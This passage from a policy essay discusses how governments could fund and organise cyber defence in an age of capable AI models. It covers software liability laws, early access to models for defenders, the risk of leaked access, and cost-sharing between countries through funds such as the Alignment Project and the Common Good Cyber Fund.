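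This is a good argument against paying to repair commercial products. If the vendor had to compensate its customers, it would spend the $2 million. Regulation can have the same effect without a lawsuit. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. Since September 2026 makers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. Most of the other duties apply from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate EU product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them or destroys their data.

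The argument is much weaker for software that volunteers give away. Nobody at the PHP Foundation profits when a bank uses its code, and a volunteer who faced a lawsuit would probably stop publishing. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore exempts people who develop free software outside any business, and places lighter duties, without fines, on foundations that support it. It makes companies that build the free code into their products responsible for checking it, reporting any flaw they find to its maintainers and sharing any repair they write. That should bring in some of the private effort that open-source projects lack, though the maintainers will still have to review what the companies send.

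Even a well-enforced law leaves gaps. A site owner who installs PHP on a rented server isn't selling a product, so the act doesn't apply. Most of the duties also don't apply to products already on sale before December 2027 unless their makers change them substantially. Liability stops deterring a company once the damage exceeds its assets, since a vendor with $1 million can't pay $10 million. Court cases can also take years, which is too long to protect a hospital from an attack this winter.

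When a commercial product has an urgent flaw, a government could fix it first and charge the vendor later. Since 1980, American environmental law has let the government do this with toxic sites, cleaning them up and recovering the cost from the polluters. Applying this approach to software would require a clear rule on which flaws count as careless, because even good engineers make mistakes.

Britain has relied more on persuasion. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Dan Jarvis argued that no government can make security decisions on behalf of every business. Another minister had written to more than 180 leading companies asking them to sign a security pledge, according to Computer Weekly (2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told ITPro that the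 plans contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The £415 million came with no matching duty for vendors, so taxpayers pay for some risks that vendors could reduce more cheaply.

### Giving defenders earlier access

A government can also help defenders without paying for a new tool, by persuading an AI company to give them a capable model before attackers can get it. This is called differential access. Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described three versions in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). A company can encourage wide use of tools that pose little danger, give users different levels of access after checking who they are, or limit access to a small vetted group. Project Glasswing began with the strictest version, giving access to about 50 organisations. OpenAI's access programme for the biosecurity lab is also selective.

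The head start only helps if defenders can finish their work before it ends. Suppose maintainers get a model 90 days before attackers have anything comparable, and need 30 days to find and repair the worst flaws. Operators then have 60 days to install the repairs. At the median delay of 174 days that Bitsight measured, most would still be exposed when the head start ended. Early access for maintainers therefore needs to come with help for the operators who install the repairs.

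Giving more defenders access also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance a month of losing control of its access, 50 recipients have a 14% chance of at least one leak in three months, and 1,000 recipients have a 95% chance. A leak is less serious than theft of the model, because the company can watch for strange behaviour and cut off a stolen account. Still, the added risk explains why a company would start with a short list.

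AI companies usually decide who gets access themselves. They have good reasons to pick large technology firms, whose products reach billions of people and whose engineers can use the model immediately. But those firms are also important customers and could have afforded to pay. A volunteer maintainer who works under a pseudonym may fail an identity check, and a small hospital may have nobody to fill in the application. Security firms outside the programme also lose business to rivals inside it.

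Most small hospitals need someone to use the model on the software they share, and then someone to help them install the repairs, rather than access to the model themselves. A public body could list the software libraries on which hospitals, water companies and emergency services depend, ask AI companies to give the libraries' maintainers priority, and pay for the maintainers' time. It could also require recipients to share what they learn with everyone who runs the same software. This would not cover each hospital's own settings and private software, which a national team such as NERV could examine with the hospital's permission.

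Access can also end if a company retires a model, raises its price or changes its rules, or if the company's home government restricts exports. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Mint, but such access depends on voluntary cooperation. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called in July 2026 for a regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes enforcing the voluntary promises, including testing before release, that most leading companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Either change would make access depend less on companies' goodwill, though a company could respond by releasing its models later in Britain.

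Narayan has acknowledged that much of the technology Britain relies on comes from abroad, and called this a question of national security and democratic power. Money alone won't solve this problem soon. The October package adds £60 million (about $80 million) to a fund that invests in British AI companies, while CNA reports that Anthropic spent more than $12 billion on its operations in the previous year.

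A cheaper precaution is to make switching easy. A government can require that any defence it funds works with models from at least two companies, and that the tests and data belong to the public. It can also keep a downloadable model ready as a backup. That model would probably be several months behind the best, but running a vulnerability centre on it would be far better than not being able to run the centre at all.

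### Free riding between countries

Countries have the same incentive as companies to let others pay. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, applied Olson's argument about large members to alliances and showed that big countries tend to carry more than their share of a common defence. Suppose repairing a software library costs £50 million and is worth £1 billion to the world, shared in proportion to the size of each economy. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so it would gain about £250 million and might pay for the whole repair. Britain has about 3% and would gain about £30 million, so it would not pay for the repair alone. But if five countries of Britain's size split the cost, each would pay £10 million and be about £20 million better off.

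Each of the five countries would prefer the other four to pay. One remedy is for each to promise its £10 million only if the rest do the same. A country that refuses then stops the project and loses its £20 million gain. This works when every contribution is essential. If four countries would go ahead anyway at £12.5 million each, the fifth can still free ride, and the four may sensibly accept this because each still gains £17.5 million.

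The Internet Society and the Global Cyber Alliance, both non-profits, launched the Common Good Cyber Fund in June 2025 to share such costs, with a few million dollars from Britain and Canada. It supports non-profits that protect the internet in general or people at high risk of attack, such as journalists. Services of this kind have had trouble when they relied on a single sponsor. The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet every day and sends free warnings to national response teams in most countries. Cisco had paid for most of its work for about 15 years when it withdrew in 2020, and Shadowserver had to find new donors and move its computers within months. A fund backed by several governments should be less fragile, though this one is still very small for the number of countries that benefit.

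The Alignment Project has raised more by including companies and charities. Britain's AI Security Institute started it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project had chosen 60 research teams in eight countries. Anyone can use what the teams publish, so governments that gave nothing also benefit. Britain gains contact with the researchers and a say in what they study, which helps explain why it was willing to go first. The companies also gain some of that influence, so reviewers who do not work for them should choose the projects.

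Pooling money helps a country less if it lacks access to models. Most countries have no company that makes leading models, and few buy enough AI services to bargain alone. Poorer countries may have older software and fewer people to repair it, so they could suffer attacks sooner than other countries and get defences later. These weaknesses also matter to rich countries, because attackers can use captured servers anywhere and a new virus can cross a border within a day.

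Such countries do have things that others need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies abroad could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO members agreed on the system under which companies contribute to the cost of the flu laboratories. Vaccine makers also sign agreements to reserve part of their production, often around 10%, for the WHO in a pandemic. No severe flu pandemic has yet tested these agreements, and a government might still block exports when its own citizens want the doses.

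Countries without AI companies could seek a similar bargain, offering wastewater samples, reports of new attacks and hospitals willing to test a repair in return for early warnings and a guaranteed amount of model use. They would have a better chance as a group, since together they are a large market. They would still need their own engineers and laboratory staff, so a pooled fund that gave them only model credits would leave much of the work undone.
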